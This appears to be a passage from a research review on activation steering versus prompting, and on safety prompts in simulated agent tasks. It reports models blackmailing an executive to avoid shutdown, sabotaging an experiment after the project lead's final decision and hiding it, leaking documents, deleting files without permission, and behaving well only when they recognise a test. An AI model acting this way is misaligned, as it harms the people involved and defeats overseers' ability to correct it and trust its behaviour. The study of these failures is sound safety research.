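To get a combined side effect, the researchers divided each of the eleven losses by the range of its metric and averaged the results. A value of 0.10 means the model lost an average of ten percentage points. They also tested most steering methods at 14 strengths and plotted a curve of side effects against the intended change, because a method tested at only one strength may look harmless just because that strength was low.

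On both models, every activation steering method that expressed the concept more than the main prompting baseline also had a larger combined side effect. At its best overall setting, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Prompting raised the concept score less than A-PSR did and had a smaller combined side effect.

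A-PSR may still be the better choice for a developer who needs more of the concept than the prompt delivers and can accept the side effects. In SteerScope's English tests, A-PSR raised AxBench's overall score over the unsteered model by 0.95 on the smaller model and 1.18 on the larger, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for prompting. This is compatible with the earlier finding because extra concept can make up for lost relevance in the overall score, which leaves out nine of the eleven side effects.

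The comparison favoured steering in one respect. Most steering methods had 14 chances to beat prompting, which used a single prompt per concept, written by another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

### How much the weights matter

Weighting all eleven side effects equally is arbitrary, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When every possible set was equally likely, in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger, no other method beat the prompt on both the concept and the combined side effect. These figures dropped to 89% and 92% when the weights fell mostly on a few metrics. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt.

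The average can also hide a serious problem, so SteerScope's combined score is a poor safety test, though it is a reasonable summary of general damage. If steering raised the harmful compliance rate by 30 percentage points and changed nothing else, the combined side effect would be 0.027, which looks negligible, and an improvement on another metric could cancel it. SteerScope also appears to send its harmful requests without the attacks under which Li and colleagues saw the largest increases.

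### The same vectors in other languages

The researchers next tested methods trained on English examples on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using 50 concepts and the strengths that had worked best in English. The table gives changes from the unsteered model on the judge's scales of 0 to 2, first for English and then for the average of the other languages. *Retention* is the share of the English gain in overall score that remained in the other languages.

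| Model and method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B, difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompting | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 95% |
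| Gemma-2-9B, A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B, difference of means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 88% |

The concept's presence in the answers barely changed for all three methods. But in the smaller model, difference of means lost more than half of its overall gain because the answers became less relevant and less fluent. Of the 13 methods that had a clear effect on this model, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and nine lost more fluency.

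The paper doesn't explain why the concept still appears in the answers when their quality drops. Perhaps the later layers represent a topic in much the same way in Korean as in English, so the same steering vector conveys it equally well in both. Relevance and fluency depend on how much disturbance the model can tolerate, and a small model can probably tolerate less in Korean. The results for the larger model fit this explanation, since its loss of fluency under difference of means rose only from 0.14 to 0.20. The steering strengths may also have been too high for the other languages.

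Prompted answers also became less relevant, so steering isn't responsible for all of the loss. The fluency scores may be too high for all of the methods. The judge's instructions don't mention the language of the request, so a model that switched to English could still get full marks.

### What steering can do that a prompt can't

A developer can set the steering strength to any value and keep increasing it past the point where a prompt stops working. This is an advantage in the smaller Gemma. SteerScope's second prompting baseline, a fixed instruction to include the concept even if the answer made no sense, raised the concept score by only 0.77, compared with 1.31 for A-PSR.

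In the larger model, the blunt instruction raised the concept score by 1.45, slightly more than A-PSR did at its chosen strength, so strong effects there don't require steering. But the instruction lowered relevance by 0.51 points, compared with only 0.20 for A-PSR, so steering may still be the less damaging way to get a very strong effect. This comparison leaves out other side effects because the researchers don't report numbers on them for this pair.

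Weak steering sometimes improved scores that it wasn't meant to affect. On the smaller Gemma, some vectors raised accuracy on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, at low strengths. Reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Random disturbance would not depend on direction in this way, and in the theorem of Wolf and colleagues the expected loss is the same in both directions. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* attributes the gains to entanglement between the concept and the ability. This is plausible as a claim about behaviour, but the experiment did not examine the model's representations. The gains would also be hard to exploit, since a developer would have to test vectors to find the ones that help.

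### Learned and unlearned vectors

In SteerScope, methods that learned their vectors by gradient descent generally had better trade-offs than those that computed them from average activations or took them from a sparse autoencoder. Heyman and Vandeputte help show where the improvement comes from. They steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and adjusted the steering strength until the answers were as coherent as prompted ones. The table gives the average trait score out of 100.

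| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Learned vector, one layer | 55.2 | 51.1 | 50.5 |
| Learned vector with a separate strength for each token, one layer | 71.2 | 76.5 | 61.5 |
| Learned vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| A-PSR (separate strengths, every layer) | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

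When the researchers steered at a single layer, learning the vector and varying its strength between tokens each helped a good deal. Varying the strength mattered much less when they steered at every layer. They found that the later layers partly redistribute the effect of constant-strength steering to the tokens where a prompt would have acted, which may explain the difference.

Learning a steering vector does not guarantee that it works well. One of the learned vectors in AxBench scored 0.03, far below difference of means. The successful versions in the table were trained on a better target, the activations that a working prompt produces. A-PSR is therefore an unusual alternative to prompting, because a developer needs successful prompts to train it.

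Steering also needs more data. SteerScope normally used 144 examples per concept. In a separate test with 24, A-PSR raised the overall score by 0.63 on the smaller Gemma and 0.91 on the larger, less than prompting's 0.79 and 1.06. Difference of means kept more of its effect with few examples, but its effect was smaller to begin with.

The benchmarks may underrate difference of means, though. SteerScope steered at layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller one and 48% of the way through the larger. In AxBench, difference of means scored 0.18 at layer 20 of the smaller model and 0.30 at layer 10. A-PSR acts at every layer, so it doesn't depend on the choice of layer.

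The source of the activations also matters. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared vectors from different parts of the text while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. Activations at the end of a prompt gave the strongest steering on average, while activations from answers that displayed the behaviour were among the weakest. Both benchmarks build their vectors from example answers. A better layer and source would probably narrow the gap between steering and prompting, but the gap is wide. In AxBench, the highest score for difference of means was 0.32, at a layer where prompting scored 1.08.

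### Steering summaries

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025; published at EACL 2026) compared steering and prompting on a more ordinary task, summarisation. Thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarised chats, news stories and scientific papers. The study used difference-of-means vectors to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading level of the summaries. The prompts for comparison added a short phrase to the request, such as an instruction to use simple language.

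The table shows average results for the smallest Llama model on news stories. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1 and topic focus from 0 to 1. Reading level is the estimated American school grade. For the second and fourth rows, the researchers applied the vector in reverse.

| Aim | Neutral prompt | Prompt for the aim | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
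| More negative sentiment | −0.08 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Lower reading level | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Higher reading level | 12.6 | 15.2 | 13.7 | 14.3 |
| More focus on the topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

At strength 1, steering was about as effective as the prompt, except that it raised the reading level less. At strength 2, steering was more effective, but only for sentiment and topic. This advantage shrank in larger models, where the two methods were about equally effective. The researchers didn't try stronger wording, so the table compares a strong vector with a mild prompt.

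Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries, whereas strong steering clearly reduced it. In one check of the automatic scores, an LLM judge rated fluency and faithfulness to the source from 0 to 1. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 1 to 2, fluency fell from 0.98 to 0.93 to 0.45, and faithfulness from 0.93 to 0.92 to 0.69. Toxicity was the hardest property to produce. At the strengths needed to overcome safety training, the summaries often turned into loops of toxic words.

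Steering also made models invent facts that suited the requested tone. One article described criticism of Finnair over its flights in Ukrainian airspace. With positive steering, the smallest Llama model wrote that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". The researchers checked 25 news summaries per setting by hand and counted contradictions of the source. For the smallest Llama model, steering sentiment at strength 1.5 raised the count from 4 to 9 in the positive direction and to 10 in the negative direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from 1 to 4 with positive steering and to 3 with negative steering.

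The samples are small, but the result for the 8B model is worrying because its automatic quality scores were stable over the same range of steering strengths. The researchers did not count contradictions in prompted summaries, and prompting a model to be optimistic about bad news might also cause some.

### Using a prompt and a vector together

Braun and colleagues got the strongest control by combining a prompt and a steering vector with the same aim. In Gemma 3 12B, this combination moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same effect. Cho and colleagues also combined the two methods in their style repairs, but with a different aim for each.

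At the same steering strength, steering with a prompt could damage summaries more than steering alone, especially above strength 1. It is fairer to compare them at equal effect, which the combination can reach with a much weaker vector. Braun and colleagues conclude that moderate steering with a prompt offers the best balance, and their curves support this for every property except toxicity.

Neither prompting nor moderate steering alone made Llama-3.2-3B produce many toxic summaries, but the two together did. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues predicts this kind of result. It adds the effects of prompts and steering in log-odds, so a prompt and a vector that each change the output little alone can change it a lot together. A developer who tests a vector only with neutral prompts could therefore miss what a user can do by combining it with other prompts.

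Heyman and Vandeputte found similar gains with formatting instructions, such as a ban on commas or a request for an answer in JSON. Combining the written instruction with a learned vector added at one layer raised the share of correct answers in all four models they tested, for example from 62% to 86% in Mistral-7B and from 86% to 93% in Gemma-2-9B. Coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100 in Mistral-7B but hardly changed in Gemma-2-9B. Even a difference-of-means vector helped, though by less than one percentage point in Mistral-7B.

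### Larger models and other behaviours

The models in AxBench and SteerScope date from 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters. Current models follow instructions far better, which makes prompting much more effective. From the smaller Gemma to the larger, prompting's AxBench score at layer 20 rose from 0.73 to 1.08, and the loss of relevance it caused in SteerScope's English test fell from 0.11 to 0.04. Steering also does less damage to the output of larger models, but in the summarisation study, which went up to 70 billion parameters, prompting improved more with size than steering did. The balance has probably shifted further towards prompting since 2024, but none of these studies tested a frontier model.

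The ranking also depends on the behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports the same steering scores for Llama 3.1 8B as Bas and Novak, along with scores for prompting. Steering scored two to three points higher than prompting on personality traits and misaligned behaviours, but about 22 points lower on stock characters and 38 lower on public figures. AxBench and SteerScope mostly test whether a model can mention a topic, so they provide little evidence about traits such as sycophancy or deception, where difference of means seems to be most competitive. However, the trait scores measure only the intended behaviour, and steering's lead of two or three points could easily disappear if side effects were also counted.

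## Instructions against misconduct in simulated agent tasks

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as an email account or a command line, to carry out a task over several steps. Most developers who build agents on frontier models can't access the model's activations, so they rely on the system prompt to prevent harmful actions. Sometimes other parts of the same prompt give the model a reason to take those actions.

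In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which models handled email for a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the emails reveal that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. Many models blackmailed the executive. When Anthropic added "do not jeopardize human safety" to the system prompt, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, according to *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a post that repeats the experiment with smaller models.

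The instruction had a very strong effect when measured by odds, but it is still a poor safeguard because it fails more than a third of the time. The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A blackmail rate of 96% means odds of 96/4, or 24, and a rate of 37% means odds of 37/63, or about 0.59. The *odds ratio* between them is about 41, so one sentence divided the odds of blackmail by about 41. The same odds ratio would reduce a rate of 2% to 0.05%.

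### Varying the instruction along with everything else

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran a much larger experiment on what makes agents misbehave. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models over 628,653 runs in 11 simulated environments. They registered their questions and most of their analysis in advance.

The experiments measured *unsanctioned behaviour*, meaning actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or human intentions. In one environment, the model sorts Slack messages for a chief executive and can hide a message that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it reviews security alerts and can dismiss one about an AI trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. An LLM judge checked each run for one specific act.

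The researchers varied 12 factors. Six of them, which they call strategic, should matter to an agent that pursues a goal by whatever means work: whether the system prompt gives it a goal, whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want, whether it faces replacement, whether anyone will review its actions, whether the misconduct would achieve anything, and whether its reasoning is private. The other six include the date, the amount of irrelevant material and several kinds of instruction. Two of these instructions resemble what developers write. The table paraphrases the five versions of each, from most permissive to strictest, and gives the share of runs that used each version.

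| Instruction about misaligned behaviour | Instruction about independence |
|---|---|
| Think for yourself and don't feel bound by common norms (40%) | Solve problems alone, without hand-holding (40%) |
| Neutral (45%) | Feel free to act independently (30%) |
| Do nothing the user would not want (5%) | Neutral (20%) |
| Do nothing commonly thought of as "misalignment" (5%) | When uncertain, lean towards consulting humans (5%) |
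| The same, with examples such as deception, sabotage and concealing information (5%) | In difficult situations, defer to humans (5%) |

For each run, the software picked the value of every factor at random and independently of the others. The researchers then fitted the formula

log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

where b is a baseline for the model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor's current value. If changing an instruction lowers its c by 0.69, the odds are halved, because e^0.69 is about 2. This has the same form as the formula of Bigelow and colleagues for examples and steering.

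Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs, which is odds of 0.25, and a prohibition halves the odds to 0.125, lowering the rate to 11%. Suppose the developer also gives the model a goal, and the company's plans conflict with that goal. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, reports that each of these two factors multiplies the odds by roughly 1.5. Together they raise the odds to 0.28 and the rate to 22%, slightly higher than before the prohibition.

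The halving is only an illustration, but in the study itself the instructions about misaligned behaviour and independence were among the four factors with the largest effects, out of 12. The other two were the goal and the goal conflict. Both instructions mattered in all four capability groups, from the one with GPT-4o to the one with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and they fairly consistently moved behaviour in the expected direction. Small changes to the wording of the user's request had practically no effect, but more specific guidance, such as how serious a problem must be before the model reports it, had a large effect.

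A developer has good reason to include a prohibition, but can't assume it will prevent misconduct. The six strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of the variation in behaviour that the formula explained, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. These shares would change with a different list of factors. The choice of model could change behaviour by much more than a factor of 1.5. In one environment adapted from Anthropic's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro misbehaved in 92% of runs and GPT-5 in none of 793.

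The formula also assumes that a prohibition reduces the odds of misconduct by the same factor whether or not the model has a conflicting goal. A developer would want to know if this is true, but the researchers didn't test it. They tested only for interactions between whether the misconduct would work and a few other factors, and found nothing significant. They have published the transcripts, about 94,000 of which should contain one of the three prohibitions, so someone else could test the assumption.

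### Newer models and the same instruction

*From 8B to Frontier*, the sequel to the post on smaller models, extended the blackmail test to 22 models, including several from 2026. Each model went through the scenario 100 times per instruction, and GPT-4o classified the responses. The table shows blackmail rates for some of the models. The figures for Gemma and Ministral come from the earlier post.

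| Model | No safety instruction | Safety instruction | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0–1% | 0–1% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% | 171 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% | 102 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% | 6 |
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 15% | 2.2 |
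| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% | 0.9 |

The newest Claude and GPT models hardly ever blackmailed anyone, with or without the safety instruction, even when told that all strategies were acceptable or that no human would review their actions. Among the other models, the instruction ranged from nearly useless to very effective, even within the DeepSeek family. A developer who switches to a new version of a model therefore has to test the prompt again.

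In two other scenarios, the safety instruction reduced the rate at which DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked confidential documents from 54% to 12%, and the rate at which it let a trapped executive die from 91% to between 10% and 13%. The instruction reduced the odds of blackmail by more (a factor of 56) than the odds of leaking (about 9), although *From 8B to Frontier* concludes that it works dramatically in these two scenarios but barely on blackmail. The blackmail rate stayed high mainly because it started at 99%. The factor of 56 is imprecise because 100 runs are too few to distinguish 99% from 95%, but a starting rate of 95% would still give a factor of about 11.

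Instructions can increase misconduct as strongly as they can reduce it. Telling Ministral 8B that all strategies were acceptable, including the use of personal information, raised its blackmail rate from 18% to 68%. The same instruction raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's leaking rate from 54% to 100%. Developers often encourage agents to be resourceful, and a sentence intended to do that could undo much of a prohibition's effect.

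The near-zero rates for the newest models may not carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test in every run. The scenario has also been public since 2025, so companies have had time to train against it or similar scenarios.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures. In one simulation, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead replies that the decision is final and restricts the agent's permission to post about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro still interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Claude Opus 4.8 interfered in 5 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7, but both told the team.

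Most of these models thus acted against an explicit decision by the person in charge at least sometimes. The simulation didn't test a general prohibition on sabotage, which might have worked better. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they developed the scenario by trying versions of it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Safety instructions in other languages

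Most of these experiments were in English. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) reports 1,584 simulations in 16 languages, in which groups of agents interact and some of the agents are instructed to behave in an aligned way. Fukui used an index to measure "collective pathology", and gives suppressing dissent, violating boundaries and withdrawing from real engagement as examples.

In the first study, with 150 simulations of ten-agent groups, a higher share of instructed agents lowered the index in English by 1.84 times its typical variation between groups. In Japanese, it raised the index by 0.77 times the typical variation. Fukui calls this reversal "alignment backfire". In another study, some agents were told to think as individuals in an attempt to fix the problem, but those agents became the main source of the pathology.

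The English result is stronger than the Japanese one because it appeared in all three model families that Fukui tested, while the Japanese reversal depended on the model. The statistical evidence for the Japanese result was also only moderate (p = 0.038), and the study that compared the three models had just 80 simulations. Of the 16 languages, eight showed the expected benefit and the other eight showed either harm or no effect, so safety instructions backfired in fewer than half of the languages tested.

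The index also measures something very different from blackmail or sabotage. A group of agents that politely suppresses disagreement may deliberate poorly without doing anything its developer prohibited. Still, a safety prompt tested in English may not have the same effect on agents working in Japanese.

### The objection that the scenarios are contrived

In a scenario Anthropic designed, an AI discovers that the executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. The blogger nostalgebraist called the scenario "so wildly, intricately bizarre" that it was unclear what a real equivalent would be, or whether the supposed misconduct would be wrong in it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has replied to such criticism that the aim was to prove that models can do something egregious that nobody told them to do, despite training meant to prevent it. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*,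 a personal post by a member of the UK AISI team, quotes both and accepts this existence proof. But it adds that the experiment can't show whether models misbehave for the reasons that theories of AI risk predict, or for a more mundane reason such as role-play.

Järviniemi and colleagues had a similar problem. In their first attempts, the models typically never misbehaved, so the researchers changed the environments until they did. Tuning a scenario this way can produce false explanations of the misconduct. Suppose a team adjusts a scenario containing a shutdown threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and finds that the misconduct stops. The threat may not have caused the misconduct, because the team tuned every other detail with the threat in place, and almost any change might have stopped it. Similarly, if researchers tune a scenario without a prohibition and then add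 one, the prohibition will look more effective than it is.

To reduce bias from tuning the environments, UK AISI tuned them on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, and reported how much each factor changes the odds of misconduct rather than how often models misbehave. This makes comparisons between factors much more trustworthy than a before-and-after test in a single hand-tuned scenario. Some bias remains for the prohibitions, because each of the three appeared in only 5% of runs and so had little influence on the tuning. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that this could make misconduct look rarer than it should under the less common settings, but they don't consider it a major limitation.

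The study's design also can't make the scenarios realistic. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised or suspected a test in 30% of the runs the researchers checked. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 called the situation a test of self-preservation and refused to take part. The judge counted this as unsanctioned behaviour because the model hadn't passed on the security alert. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates more realistic deployments, partly to reduce this problem.

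### Conflicting goals instead of entangled representations

Some of the behaviour that these studies count as misconduct looks more like confusion about whom to obey. In one UK AISI environment, a director asks the model to email a colleague and oppose a purchase of computer chips on ethical grounds. In some runs, the system prompt also includes instructions to put practical outcomes before abstract principles and to be wary of harming the company's interests. Reopening the decision could cost the company tens of millions of dollars. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at length about which instruction took priority, then asked the director to confirm before sending anything. This counted as unsanctioned behaviour because the request was urgent and the model hadn't carried it out.

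An instruction to consult humans could even increase the measured misconduct in this environment, since the judge penalises consulting the director. The environment also contributed heavily to one of the study's main findings, that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of goals and goal conflict became much smaller in the two more capable groups of models. Most other factors had about the same effects as before.

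UK AISI suggests that if clarifying an instruction stops the misconduct, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation, and that if a goal conflict increases it, misalignment becomes a more likely one. The second inference is weaker when the goal comes from the system prompt, because a model told to put business results first may be obeying one instruction at the expense of another, as the small models with two opposing roles did in the experiments on prompts. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* also warns that conflicting directives can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is only an artefact of the set-up.

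The experiments on smaller models support this reading. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28% of runs when it had a conflicting goal and a deadline for its shutdown. The safety instruction lowered this to 15%, but removing either the conflict or the shutdown threat eliminated blackmail. A developer may therefore prevent more misconduct by removing a conflict from the prompt than by prohibiting the misconduct. Removing the conflict won't always be enough, since DeepSeek Chat still blackmailed in 24% of runs when it faced only the threat.

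In the UK AISI study, whether misconduct would work also had a surprisingly small effect on the models' behavior, although it should matter a great deal to an agent that breaks rules to achieve a goal. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were responding to the more conspicuous parts of the story. They caution that their clues about whether an action would work were often subtle, while the conflicts and threats sometimes filled several paragraphs.

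Even a model with perfectly separate directions for "serve the company's mission" and "do what the user wants" has to choose between them when the prompt makes them incompatible, so these failures don't require entangled representations. Overlap between the representations might still make the choice worse. Researchers could test this on the models in the UK AISI study that have public weights, such as Llama 3.3 70B, by measuring how a prohibition changes the activations with and without a conflicting goal. If the change is the same in both cases and the model still misbehaves, the goal probably overrides the prohibition at a later step. If the change is much smaller with the conflicting goal, the goal is interfering with how the model represents the prohibition.

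## Observations of frontier models and deployed chatbots

Most of what outsiders know about steering frontier models comes from the companies that build them. Anthropic, for example, has published detailed experiments on its Claude models. Outsiders can more easily notice when prompts go wrong, because users see a deployed chatbot follow them.

### Political and social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers took 29 sparse autoencoder directions with labels related to social bias or politics and added each one at strengths from −20 to 20. They checked general ability with MMLU and a set of biomedical questions. For all 29 directions, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range.

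Moderate strengths still had side effects. Raising the "gender bias awareness" direction from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Going by the label, one might have expected the gender bias score to fall. Anthropic points out that such labels describe the texts in which a direction is active, which need not match its effect on the output.

The researchers also had the model choose between opposing statements on abortion and immigration. The table shows how much the share of anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers changed, in percentage points, between strengths −5 and 5.

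| Direction | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +22 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | about −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |
| Immigration | – | +4 |

The pro-life direction changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the immigration direction did. Anthropic suggests the underlying concepts may be correlated. That seems likely, because opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often occur together in American politics, and presumably they also do in the training text.

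Steering with the neutrality direction raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic interprets as a neutral position, but a model that chose at random would also score 50%. The result for a "multiple perspectives" direction is more convincing. Turning it up reduced bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including by 17% for age, without lowering accuracy on that test.

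These results are noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from ten answers. They also looked through hundreds of combinations of directions and bias scores, so some of the surprising pairs could be due to chance. In a small preliminary comparison on abortion and immigration, prompts were about as effective and selective as steering.

Anthropic had earlier let the public try a much stronger version of the same method. For a short time in 2024, anyone could talk to a version of Claude whose Golden Gate Bridge direction had been amplified. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", as he reports in his own post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*. The direction clearly represented the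 bridge, but the steering applied whether or not the bridge was relevant.

### Steering Claude away from the idea of a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, could not rule out that this recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic used steering to investigate and published the results in the model's *System Card* (2025), a report on its pre-release tests.

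The main experiment used 100 fictional scenarios that gave Claude a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct while logging was off. Without steering, Claude never misbehaved, and it wrote in more than 80% of its answers that the situation looked like a test.

The researchers then steered against 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token. Ten were sparse autoencoder directions with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations at the end of two short prompts. In one pair, for example, one prompt called the scenario fictional and the other called it real. Steering against any of the 14 made Claude mention tests less often, and in some cases it also led to misconduct. The table shows the results for these scenarios and two other sets.

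| Scenarios | Mentions of a test, unsteered | Misconduct, unsteered | Misconduct, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical opportunities (100) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the steering, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that test awareness probably accounts for some of the improvement during training, but not all of it. The table supports the "not all" part only if the steering removed the model's test awareness.

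In the main experiment, ten random autoencoder directions with the same length as the other autoencoder directions caused no misconduct, so steering of that size is not enough on its own to make the model misbehave. This control is less informative about the four vectors built from prompts, because the researchers did not give them the same length. They also chose the steering strengths by trial and error to get the largest visible effect without seriously damaging the text.

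### What the vectors might have removed

Steering against test awareness could also have removed something else. Anthropic considered whether some of the vectors combine test awareness with ethical behaviour. It could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, since neither the prompts nor the labels mention ethics. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that steering weakened suspicion in general, because a direction for "fake or suspicious content" might help a model recognise a forged invoice as well as a test.

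This affects what the experiment can tell us about behaviour outside tests. Suppose the log-odds of misconduct are

−1 − 2T − 2S

where T is 1 if the model represents the situation as a test and 0 otherwise, and S is 1 or 0 depending on whether it represents the request as suspicious. In a test that looks both artificial and suspicious, the log-odds are −5 and the misconduct rate is 0.7%. An equally suspicious real request has T = 0, which gives a rate of 4.7%. A vector that sets only T to zero would predict this rate correctly. A vector that sets both to zero would give 27%, which is far too high.

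The error can also go the other way. If a vector only stops the model from *mentioning* the test, T is still 1 and the rate stays at 0.7%. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic's steering of that later model reduced spoken test awareness but, in some comparisons, had little effect on unspoken awareness. So we can't treat the steered misconduct rate as an upper or lower limit on the rate in real use.

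Steering may also have made Claude deliberate less. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing anything about whether it should. Unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually do write about this. Anthropic suggests that the vector may have put the model into a mode of taking every available action, or impaired its reasoning. Impaired reasoning is a less natural explanation for another example, in which Claude trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE" and wrote that it was violating the policy in order to improve performance.

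The researchers also checked whether the directions matter when nobody steers the model. They took 1,000 answers from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and examined those that did not mention a test. Activity along four of the directions predicted which of these answers were misaligned, but only slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that the directions affect ordinary behaviour, though they explain little of it.

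### Better controls in 2026

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a similar experiment with a better control. An automated process wrote many pairs of prompts for three concepts: recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The control vectors also came from pairs of similar sentences, but on neutral subjects, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. This tests whether any vector built this way would do the same damage.

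The researchers steered an early version of the model in automated audits, in which one AI model sets up a scenario and plays the other roles, and a judge scores the result. Steering against the three concepts moderately increased misaligned behaviour, with the largest effect on cooperation with harmful requests. Effects on deception were small, with no conversation scoring above 4 out of 10. The neutral vectors had weaker or no significant effects. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6.

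Neutral vectors can show that a steering vector's content matters, but not which part of it matters. A vector for suspicion of users, built from prompts that never mention tests, would be a more demanding control. If it increased cooperation with misuse by the same amount, the original result would be weak evidence about test awareness. Anthropic had already raised the related possibility that Opus 4.6 recognises misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested. If so, the same protection would also work on real requests.

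Researchers could use real conversations to test whether steering increases cooperation with harmful requests by suppressing test awareness. Using a tool that translates activations into text, Anthropic found unspoken test awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from employees' coding sessions with Mythos Preview. In the audits, 7.6% of turns showed spoken or unspoken awareness. Researchers could steer the model on real requests for harmful help that showed no sign of test awareness. If cooperation still rose, the vectors would have to be removing something other than that awareness.

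Results for other 2026 models differ. The technology site allthings.how reports that this kind of steering increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and that Anthropic released the model without fully resolving the question. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that test awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

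### Calm vectors and destructive actions

The Mythos Preview card also gives a clearer example of a side effect that matters for safety. Anthropic collected coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had taken destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. The researchers cut each session off just before the destructive step and let the model continue, with and without steering.

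Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less likely. The calm vectors also reduced how often the model thought before acting, and thinking generally made destructive actions rarer. Vectors for being cautious, analytical or perfectionist increased thinking and reduced destructive actions. A developer who made a coding agent calmer to improve its tone might therefore make it more reckless, and a test of its tone would not detect this.

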